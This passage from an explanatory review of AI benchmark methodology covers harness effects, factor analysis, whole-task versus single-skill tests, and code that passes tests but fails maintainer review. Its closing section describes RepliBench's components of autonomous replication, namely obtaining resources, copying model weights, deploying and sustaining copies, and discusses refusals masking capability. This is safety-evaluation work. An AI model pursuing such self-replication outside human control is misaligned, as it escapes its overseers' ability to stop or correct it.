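An agent may take a different path each time it attempts a task, so an unchanged system's score varies somewhat between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used this variation as a baseline for comparing harnesses. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool runs commands, and repeated some runs with nothing changed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved for the four models they tested on 445 SWE-bench tasks. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is from a rerun.

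| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |

Most of the differences between harnesses are small. In eight of the twelve pairwise comparisons, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. On a separate set of 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness.

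There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the hard tasks it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This is again an interaction between model and harness, so a ranking of harnesses made with one model can be wrong for another. The 14-point lead is less certain because it comes from only 45 tasks, even with two runs of each harness.

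Cost varied more than accuracy across harnesses. For one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, while for others the difference was below 10%. Dan and colleagues also found that the harness affected cost more than accuracy for open models on SWE-bench Pro.

These results partly conflict with the larger gaps on leaderboards, but the studies compare different things. Liu and Han tested three finished products under similar conditions. They cite an earlier study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a basic connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A score gap between a well-connected harness and a badly connected one would therefore mostly reflect the connection.

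Harnesses may matter most when the model runs into a limit. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared a harness that kept the full task history with a version that shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck. The second version solved more SWE-bench tasks when the model had little room for text, but the two did about equally well when it had plenty. OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B fit this pattern, since some of the model's replies reached the length limit and OpenCode did not let it continue them.

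Newer models may depend less on an elaborate harness. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.9 points higher on SWE-bench in its developer's harness than in mini-SWE-agent. The gap was 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The trend is only suggestive, because the published scores come from different sources rather than a controlled comparison, and Gemini comes from another developer.

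### Scores for the model and harness together

The joint score of model and harness is the right measurement for someone choosing a coding agent or one of the chat products in Microsoft's Office benchmark. Gorinova and colleagues argue that benchmarks should measure this combination because developers use the two together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that this reflects real use, but point out that a ranking of models has a different purpose.

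The label should therefore include both the model and the harness. Dan and colleagues do this in their results table, where Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the revised SWE-bench Pro tasks and Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent solved 97.5%. This clearly compares the two systems, but it does not show which model would do better if both used the same harness.

Several of these researchers want more detailed disclosure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes the tools, retry rules, treatment of long histories and checks on the model's work. Gorinova and colleagues would require each leaderboard entry to identify its model, harness version, environment and dataset version, and to include at least one run in which something other than the model changes. Berriche and colleagues propose a similar, machine-readable card for every task in a benchmark, covering its prompt,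 limits and scoring rules. Across their eight benchmarks, they could not reproduce 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone.

Readers can learn from disclosure that two scores came from different set-ups, but not how much the difference affected the scores. To estimate that effect, Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, and Liu and Han recommend reporting the result of an unchanged rerun alongside any difference between harnesses. Both add to the cost of an evaluation.

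## Statistical patterns across many models and benchmarks

Rerunning a model under several conditions costs money, but leaderboards already list scores for thousands of models on dozens of tests. If two benchmarks depend on different skills, some models should do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers have therefore tried to identify separate skills from these scores.

### Which tests should agree

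Psychologists expect tests of the same ability to give similar results (*convergent validity*) and tests of different abilities to agree less closely (*discriminant validity*). If two retrieval benchmarks rank models no more similarly than a retrieval benchmark and a reasoning benchmark do, the scores don't support treating retrieval as a separate ability.

Tests can also rank models similarly because they share a format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each ability with each method. A tester could measure retrieval and reasoning with both multiple-choice and JSON replies, making four tests. If the two JSON tests rank models more similarly than the two retrieval tests do, format affects the rankings more than retrieval does.

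In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to existing benchmarks, which don't form such a neat design. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claim to measure. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the average ones, and four whose model rankings differed from older published results, probably because of answer formatting.

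Benchmarks labeled "reasoning" and "knowledge" often agreed as closely with each other as with benchmarks under their own label. The researchers tried to predict which individual questions each model would get right, first assuming that a pair of benchmarks measured one ability, then that it measured two. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Assuming two abilities raised AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. The two labels therefore do not mark a clear division.

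The method can detect separate abilities where they exist. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, assuming two abilities instead of one raised AUC by 0.062.

For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed better than a shared label did, with coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for the label. When they distinguished only between scoring by an AI judge and all other scoring, the label had no positive effect. However, format and label overlap because several refusal benchmarks use AI judges, so the analysis can separate the two only through exceptions such as a multiple-choice refusal test, which grouped with other multiple-choice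 benchmarks.

Some benchmarks may measure something other than what their name suggests. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ did correlate more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

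Agreement between benchmarks cannot reveal a fault they all share. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) recommends also comparing scores with a result from outside the benchmarks. For a benchmark of medical exam questions, that could be how accurately the same models diagnose real patients from hospital records.

### How factor analysis works

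Factor analysis extends these comparisons to many tests at once. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), the tasks take the place of questions on a psychological test, and the models take the place of the people answering them. The basic equation is

x = L*f* + e

Here *x* is a model's list of test scores, *f* is its list of factor scores, and *e* is the part of each test score that the factors don't explain. *L* contains the *loadings*, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The analyst knows only *x* for each of many models and has to estimate the rest.

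The scores below are invented.

| Model | Arithmetic 1 | Arithmetic 2 | Search 1 | Search 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 80 | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| H | 80 | 82 | 40 | 38 |
| J | 40 | 42 | 80 | 78 |
| K | 40 | 38 | 40 | 42 |
| M | 67 | 68 | 65 | 66 |
| N | 53 | 55 | 52 | 50 |

Suppose a leaderboard lists only G, H, J and K. The two arithmetic tests correlate almost perfectly with each other, as do the two search tests, but arithmetic and search are practically uncorrelated. Explaining these scores requires two factors, one for each skill.

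If the leaderboard instead lists G, K, M and N, every pair of tests has a correlation above 0.96, and one factor explains nearly all the variation in scores. The tests still require two skills, but no model in this group is good at one and bad at the other. The number of factors therefore depends on the models in the sample as well as on the tests.

### One large factor

Real leaderboards look more like the second group. The table shows the share of variation that each of four studies attributed to its largest factor or component. Most details of the first three studies come from a later thesis by Ryan Othniel Kearns. The shares are only roughly comparable, because the first is a share of the variation that tests have in common and the others are shares of all variation.

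| Study | Models | Tests | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) | 29 | 34 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard tasks | 65.6% |
| *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |

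The first study found three factors, labeled comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. It had fewer models than tests, and its statistical fit was poor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) tried to divide tasks according to a theory of human abilities, but the division did not fit the data. They instead found a general factor that affected every test and a smaller one that combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

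Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or the computation used to train it. The third study, *Observational Scaling Laws*, instead predicted performance from a few summary scores calculated from benchmark results. It used principal component analysis, which resembles factor analysis but has no e term. So any quirk of a single benchmark, such as a strict format rule, goes into the summary scores.

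Model rankings can differ between tasks even when one component explains most of the variance. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, one component explained 95.25% of the variance, yet the models ranked quite differently on some similar tasks.

### Taking model size into account

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so the general factor might partly reflect size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this with results for 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The scores cover 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. All the questions are multiple-choice, and the software takes the letter the model considers most probable as its answer, so no model fails by replying in an unreadable format.

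An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Kearns calls this factor a proxy for model size, but size explained only 47.4% of the differences between models on it. Removing the effect of size from each subtask lowered the average rank correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is therefore a confound, but most of the agreement between subtasks remained after its effect was removed.

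Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which includes size explicitly. It first transforms each score to allow for guessing and for the way accuracy levels off near 100%:

B′ = β + (1/α) × log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

B is the share of correct answers, and c is the share expected from guessing. For each subtask, β reflects its difficulty and α reflects how sharply scores rise with ability. On a subtask with two options, an increase from 90% to 95% counts twice as much as an increase from 75% to 80%.

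The second equation relates the transformed scores to size:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here n is the number of parameters in a model, and w is the effect of size on each capability. L again contains the loadings, and E is the error. Each capability also has a remainder that size does not explain, so two models of the same size can differ in capability.

The next table compares this model with a factor analysis that uses the same transformed scores but leaves out size. The first three measures show how closely each model reproduces the correlations in the data. AIC and BIC also penalize a model for estimating more parameters.

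| Measure | Better if | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | Lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR | Lower | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC | Lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | Lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

Both fit well by the usual standards. Including size improves AIC and BIC but makes the other three measures slightly worse, so the claim that it gives a better model depends on the measure used.

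In the structured model, three factors replace the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The model of transformed scores without size had almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation must have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns takes the split as evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by size, but the split appears whether or not the model includes size.

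Kearns describes the first new factor as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and an intuitive grasp of meaning, and the third as keeping track of several steps. These labels are interpretations of which subtasks group together. The factors do not isolate retrieval or instruction following, because every subtask still needs several skills. A question about penguins in a table requires the model to find the right row and then reason about it. The subtasks are all multiple-choice, so any general skill at choosing letters would also appear in the factors as a capability, since E holds only what is specific to one subtask.

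### Predicting a subtask left out of the analysis

If the factors represent real capabilities, they should help predict scores on a new task. To test this, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted subtask to estimate how those scores depended on the capabilities, and predicted the highest 20%. The table gives the average squared error on the transformed scale. The last column excludes the subtask "temporal sequences", on which all three methods had their largest errors.

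| Basis of the prediction | All 19 subtasks | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 | 0.995 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 | 2.354 |

Kearns's method had a lower error than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as independent, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. Comparing the published errors subtask by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still too high to establish a difference. About 70% of the gap between the two averages comes from one subtask, temporal sequences.

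The result for model size is more certain, because both other methods beat it on every subtask. Scores on other tasks therefore provide information about a model that its size does not.

### Skills that rise and fall together

Even with separate tests of retrieval and reasoning, it can be hard to tell which skill a third benchmark depends on. Suppose a tester has scores for many models on all three and estimates the effects of the two skills with the equation

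End-to-end score = a + b₁ × retrieval + b₂ × reasoning + error

The tester can estimate b₁ only from models whose retrieval is better or worse than their reasoning would suggest. If the two skills are closely correlated, few models differ much in this way. Correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two skills. At r = 0.95 this is 1 / (1 − 0.9025), or about 10. The margin of error is the square root of that, about 3.2 times as wide. If the true value of b₁ is 0.5 and uncorrelated skills would give an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, the interval at 0.95 runs from about −0.1 to 1.1. The tester could not rule out that retrieval has no effect.

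Correlations in published data vary widely. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which would roughly double the variance. Two subtasks that Kearns studied, both about recalling attributes from lists, have a correlation of 0.93, which would multiply the variance by more than seven. Random error in test scores lowers observed correlations, so the skills themselves may be more closely related than the scores are.

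Testing more models would help here, unlike in the cases where the DINA theorem shows that no amount of data is enough. At a correlation of 0.95, a tester needs about ten times as many models as at zero correlation to get the same precision. Near-copies of models already in the sample add little, and leaderboards contain many of them. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, largely to remove redundant ones.

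Models with uneven skills, like H and J, would help more. A tester can also change retrieval's contribution directly by running the same model with and without gold evidence. That comparison works even if retrieval and reasoning rise together across every model.

A wide range of release dates also strengthens correlations between benchmark scores. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Benchmarks can therefore correlate closely across models from 2019 to 2025 even if they rank the models available in any one year differently.

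Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for a single large component in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so a single large component is not evidence that a benchmark measures a single skill.

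The same analysis found a second, much weaker component that was only borderline statistically significant. Claude models stood out on it, doing relatively well at agentic tasks and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents.

None of these methods can explain a particular wrong answer. If a model has a low factor score for search, the error is more likely to have come from search, but only the record of the run, or a rerun with gold evidence, can show whether it did.

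### What benchmark designers control for

Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by dealing with unrelated skills when they build the test. The review by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence of how often they do. It started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out clearly unsuitable articles, leaving 522, from which 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445.

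Most of the benchmarks have composite targets. The reviewers recorded 261 benchmarks as measuring the parts of their target separately and 46 as not doing so. But a benchmark can report a separate score for each topic or type of task while each score still combines retrieval, instruction following and reasoning.

Evidence that the tests work as intended was less common, and only about half the articles offered any. In total, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures depend on judgment. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

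Bean and colleagues recommend first measuring separately any skills that a task requires but is not meant to test. If a benchmark needs background knowledge, the tester should check whether each model has it and adjust the scores for any gaps. If the benchmark needs a strict format, the tester should test that format separately and allow retries. If another model extracts the answers, the tester should check its accuracy. Bean and colleagues also mention factor analysis but consider it less suitable for a single benchmark.

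Their example is GSM8K, whose problems require arithmetic as well as reading and reasoning. Its creators gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not provide one. Bean and colleagues suggest letting every model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scorer evaluates. In the advertising example, the model would reply "714.3 / 6779.5" and leave the division to the scorer. A wrong result would then suggest that the model chose the wrong figures or operation.

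*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses 18 scoring guides to rate how much of each skill the items in 63 tasks demand, and builds ability profiles of 15 models from the ratings. A Q-matrix only records whether an item needs a skill. The ratings come from the content of the items, so two skills can have separate ratings even if every model on the leaderboard is equally good at both. Estimating a model's level on each skill still requires some items that demand much of one and little of the other.

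## Whole-task scores and single-skill scores compared

A benchmark designer could go further than Bean and colleagues recommend and test each skill only on its own, as the needle-in-a-haystack test does for in-context retrieval and IFEval does for instruction following. Such tests avoid many of the confounds in end-to-end benchmarks, but they can miss failures that occur only when a model must combine several skills.

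### The case for each

The best argument for whole-task tests is that models can fail to combine skills they have separately. Du and colleagues found that models could often copy a problem out of a long text, and could solve it in a short prompt, but failed to solve it within the long text. Neither a copying test nor a short reasoning test would have predicted this.

A whole task can also test skills its designer did not think of. Suppose the company in the advertising question corrected its 2015 revenue in a footnote, and the right answer uses the corrected figure. A model that ignores footnotes will fail, even if nobody has written a test of reading footnotes. Whole-task scores are also closer to what users care about, because an analyst who needs the ratio has little use for a model that finds both figures but divides them the wrong way round.

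Single-skill tests are better than whole-task tests at locating faults. Gorinova and colleagues compare them to unit tests, which programmers write for each piece of a program in addition to integration tests of the pieces working together. An end-to-end run of a coding agent can take hours, and if it fails, the developer may have to switch components on and off to find the one responsible.

Single-skill scores are also better at detecting improvements. Suppose a model retrieves the right figures on 70% of items and does everything else right on 40%, so its end-to-end score is 28%. Its developer then raises retrieval to 80%. A retrieval test shows a gain of 10 points, while the end-to-end score rises by only 4, to 32%. If each version answers its own 500 items, chance alone would produce a difference of 4 points or more about one time in six, but a difference of 10 points or more less than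 one time in a thousand. The developer could easily conclude from the end-to-end score that the work had no effect.

### Synthetic tests and realistic tasks

One way to choose between the two kinds of test is to ask which better predicts how models perform on real work. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) began to address this question by testing 59 models on seven kinds of task, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which newer models have since overtaken. One kind of task was synthetic recall, which includes needle tests. The other six were closer to real uses, such as summarizing novels and legal documents, answering questions about books, and answering with citations.

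Needle tests and similar synthetic tasks did not reliably predict scores on realistic tasks. Most models had perfect needle scores, but open models scored well below commercial ones when a task required reasoning over the whole text or following complex instructions, and the gap widened as the input grew.

Part of the problem is that the needle test had become too easy. A test on which nearly every model scores 100% cannot predict differences between models, whatever skill it measures. Yen and colleagues kept some harder synthetic tasks in their benchmark, such as finding a key in a long list, because these correlated well with the realistic tasks. The result is therefore stronger evidence against easy single-skill tests than against single-skill tests in general.

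Different categories of realistic tasks also correlated weakly with one another, so a model's summarization score may be a poor guide to how well it cites sources. For quick checks during development, the researchers recommend question answering from retrieved passages, which predicted the other realistic tasks better than synthetic recall did. In this test, they place a passage containing the answer among others that a search engine ranked highly but that lack the answer. The model doesn't have to search outside the prompt, but the score still combines its ability to choose between plausible passages with its ability to answer the question.

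A realistic task can still give a misleading score if the scoring method is poor. Many summarization benchmarks use ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. On one of HELMET's two summarization tasks, at the longest input, GPT-4o got a ROUGE score of 17.0 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 17.3. When GPT-4o acted as the judge and checked each summary's claims against the reference, GPT-4o scored 32.9 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.3. GPT-4o was judging its own summaries, but HELMET also reports close agreement between this method and human judgments.

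Yen and colleagues also argue that HELMET is more reliable than older benchmarks because it ranks models more consistently. On RULER, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they treat as a sign of a problem with the benchmark. But a ranking that matches expectations is weak evidence of validity, because a smaller model may really be better at some tasks.

HELMET's realistic tasks are themselves benchmarks, so a test that predicts scores on them may not predict performance on real work. The same limitation applies to the 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues, which found a partial overlap between RULER scores and the ability to write long documents.

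### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare benchmark scores with real decisions, because open-source maintainers decide whether to merge each proposed change into the project's code. Most coding benchmarks instead grade the change with automated tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions and judged that none could be merged without changes.

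Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work took. Four is a very small sample, and even if half of all test-passing submissions were fit to merge, about 6% of samples that size would contain no mergeable submissions.

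METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with human-checked tasks. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

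To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. On average, approval rates were 34.9 points lower than test pass rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points lower after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment resembles the product model. It treats the approval rate as the share of changes that are good enough multiplied by the rate at which maintainers approve good changes. That is correct only if maintainers reject good AI-written code as often as they reject good human-written code. METR notes that reviewers may have recognized some of the human-written changes. If so, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

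The test results also didn't reflect a difference between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but in the maintainers' reviews, GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

The benchmark gives the agent a whole task but grades only part of the result. If people read its score as the share of real problems an agent can solve, it has what Messick calls construct underrepresentation. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults.

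Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write a project's tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems.

A wider comparison suggests a similar gap. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 changes that coding agents proposed to 61,000 projects. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, while scores on SWE-bench Verified at the time were above 70%. However, the two sets of figures come from different tasks and agents, and people may have helped with the proposed changes before submitting them.

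Benchmark designers have begun to grade more of the job. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades solutions on correctness and design. It builds on an earlier version whose criteria came from open-source maintainers. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the earlier version to 45.5%, and the model SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. SWE-2 went from third to last among the six models Cognition compared on both versions. The new version has stricter criteria and larger tasks, so the drops cannot be attributed to either alone. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such products.

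These studies show that test results overstate how much of an agent's code is ready to use. They do not show whether single-skill tests would predict real work better, because neither HELMET nor METR's studies compare both kinds of test with an outside result. A researcher could extend METR's method to do this by giving the same models separate tests of programming, documentation and adherence to a project's style, then checking whether those scores predict the maintainers' decisions better than the SWE-bench score does.

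### Whole tasks reported by type

A tester can also keep whole tasks and report the results for each type of task separately. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the coding agents that the company's researchers use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that from August to mid-October 2026, agents working without human help completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write code for running and serving models.

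Those two numbers are far more useful than an average to a manager deciding what to delegate. They also come from real assignments, which removes most doubts about realism. But each type of task is still an end-to-end task, so the numbers do not show why they differ. Writing serving code may be difficult because the agent has to understand a large existing system, because the instructions leave out important requirements, or because the programming itself is hard.

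The results also reflect which tasks people chose to delegate. OpenAI's estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so improvement in the agents may not account for the whole increase.

A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. If 30% of the assignments are monitoring and 70% are serving code, the overall rate would be 41% at OpenAI's estimated rates for each type. Reversing those shares raises it to 63% without any improvement in the agents. Reporting results by type corrects for this shift, but not for a shift toward easier tasks within each type.

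### Whole tasks with labelled errors

Another option is to examine the wrong answers and label what went wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this on an unusually large scale in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

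Kelly and colleagues found in a pilot that broad categories often mixed several skills in one question. They then tried to make each question test only one skill, so that a failure would identify the weakness. Even so, the mug question requires a model to understand the wording, see the mugs and the steam, and keep count, so the researchers still had to work out why the models failed.

An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned each wrong answer a main cause. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, including 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting objects. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle.

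The 73% figure partly reflects which questions and models the researchers included. Images accompany 58% of the questions, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. The figure also mostly reflects the weaker models, since the six lowest-ranked produced about two-thirds of all the wrong answers, while the highest-ranked, GPT-6.2 Astra, produced just over 1%. It is therefore a poor estimate of how often perception causes errors in the best models, or in ordinary use.

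The labels also have limits. The judge read only one failed response for each combination of model and question, and the researchers assumed that any other failures had the same cause. They spot-checked the labels but did not have human annotators validate them. When a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, labelled the same failures, it chose the same cause 84% of the time and attributed 72% of the failures to perception. The labels are fairly consistent, but two judges reading the same responses can make the same mistake.

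Some responses provide good evidence of where the model went wrong. The researchers classified 132 failures as slips in carrying out a simple text procedure, and in 42 of these the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different final answer. But if a response only gives a count of five mugs when there are four, it doesn't show whether the model saw a mug that wasn't there, misperceived steam, or lost count.

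The same study shows why reliable single-skill scores matter for longer work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. The gap was 29.4 points (63.0% and 92.4%) on the chance of getting all 16 answers right across four attempts at each of four variants.

Multiplying the first result by itself does not predict the second, because Opus 5.5's failures are concentrated on particular questions. If every attempt had the same independent 91.2% chance of success, the model would get all 16 right only 23% of the time, far below its actual rate.

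### Why a label is weaker evidence than an experiment

Labeling a failure identifies a plausible cause, which an experiment can test by removing that cause and checking whether the failure goes away. The failure may remain even if the label is accurate, because an item can have more than one thing wrong with it.

Model B from the earlier example retrieves the right figures on 70% of items, follows the instructions on 95% and reasons correctly on 80%, so it fails 46.8% of items. If a judge labels each failure by its first error, 30% of items are labeled as retrieval failures, which is 64% of all failures. But giving B gold evidence raises its score by only 22.8 points, from 53.2% to 76%. On the remaining 7.2% of items labeled as retrieval failures, B would have broken a rule or reasoned badly even with the right evidence. A developer who used the labels to estimate the benefit of perfect retrieval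 would overestimate it by almost a third.

Experiments also require less guessing about what happened inside the model. Kelly and colleagues ran the models with different amounts of reasoning. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort reduced its chance of 16 correct answers in a row from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Extra reasoning therefore prevents many of this model's mathematical and symbolic errors but few of its visual ones. That fits the perception labels, but something other than perception could also cause errors that reasoning does not fix.

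A more direct test would be to give the model an accurate written description of each picture, much as a gold-evidence run supplies the right documents. The description would have to list the objects without stating the total, so that the model still had to count them. If the model then counted the mugs correctly, perception had probably caused the original error. If it still miscounted, perception could not be the whole explanation.

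Experiments also have a weakness, because an intervention can change more than the tester intended. For example, giving the model gold evidence can shorten the prompt as well. Labels leave the task unchanged and can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test, so they are a good way to decide which experiment to run.

### Matching the design to the decision

Someone buying an AI system needs to know how it will perform in their own work, so whole-task tests are the best choice. The tester should use the buyer's documents and the product as sold, and grade the results by the standard the buyer would apply to an employee. METR's estimate of repair time is also useful, since code that needs 26 minutes of repair may still be worth having. Results by type of task can help the buyer decide where to use the system.

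Comparing models is harder because the conclusion is supposed to hold outside one product. To show that one model reasons better than another, a test must prevent differences in search and formatting from deciding the ranking. Changing only the search engine reversed the order of two models on BrowseComp-Plus, so the tester should either remove search or repeat the comparison with several engines.

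An end-to-end score mainly shows a developer that there is a fault. Labels can suggest where it is, and the developer can check by replacing one component at a time. A single-skill test is then a quick way to check a repair. The developer should still rerun the whole task, in case the repair has harmed something else or a different component is now limiting the score.

### Judging whether a model is dangerous

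When a benchmark tests whether a model could do something harmful, a confound that lowers the score is especially dangerous because it can make a capable model look harmless. In the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks by Berriche and colleagues, Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% under the original settings and 85.9% after repairs. A government that relied on the first score would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about computer security.

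Refusals cause a similar problem. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts at harmless questions, which accounted for 4.4 points of its shortfall on the measure that requires 16 correct answers in a row. Counting those refusals as failures is reasonable when measuring how useful the model is. In a test of dangerous abilities, a refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards but reveals little about what the model could do if someone got around them.

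A tester who wants to rule out a danger should therefore try to get the highest score the model can achieve by using a good harness, accepting answers in any format, and supplying missing pieces to see whether the model can do the rest. METR states that its 2025 results, which came from a basic harness, are not an upper limit on what agents can do. Falling short of that limit was acceptable in a study of usefulness, but a safety test would need to come much closer to it.

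*RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests the components of autonomous replication, which is an AI agent's ability to spread copies of itself without human control. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining a copy of the model, installing it on other computers, and keeping it running there. In 2025, none of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but they succeeded on many of the components and were improving rapidly.

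All five models would probably have scored close to zero on the complete task, which would have hidden that progress. Testing the components also avoids letting an agent attempt the whole task on real systems. These results are for models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Component scores only loosely constrain the score on the whole task. If a task requires four steps and a model succeeds at each on 80% of attempts, then by the bounds from *Odds Law* its success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Even that range assumes that the model does each step as well in the full task as it does separately, which the experiments on long inputs give reason to doubt.

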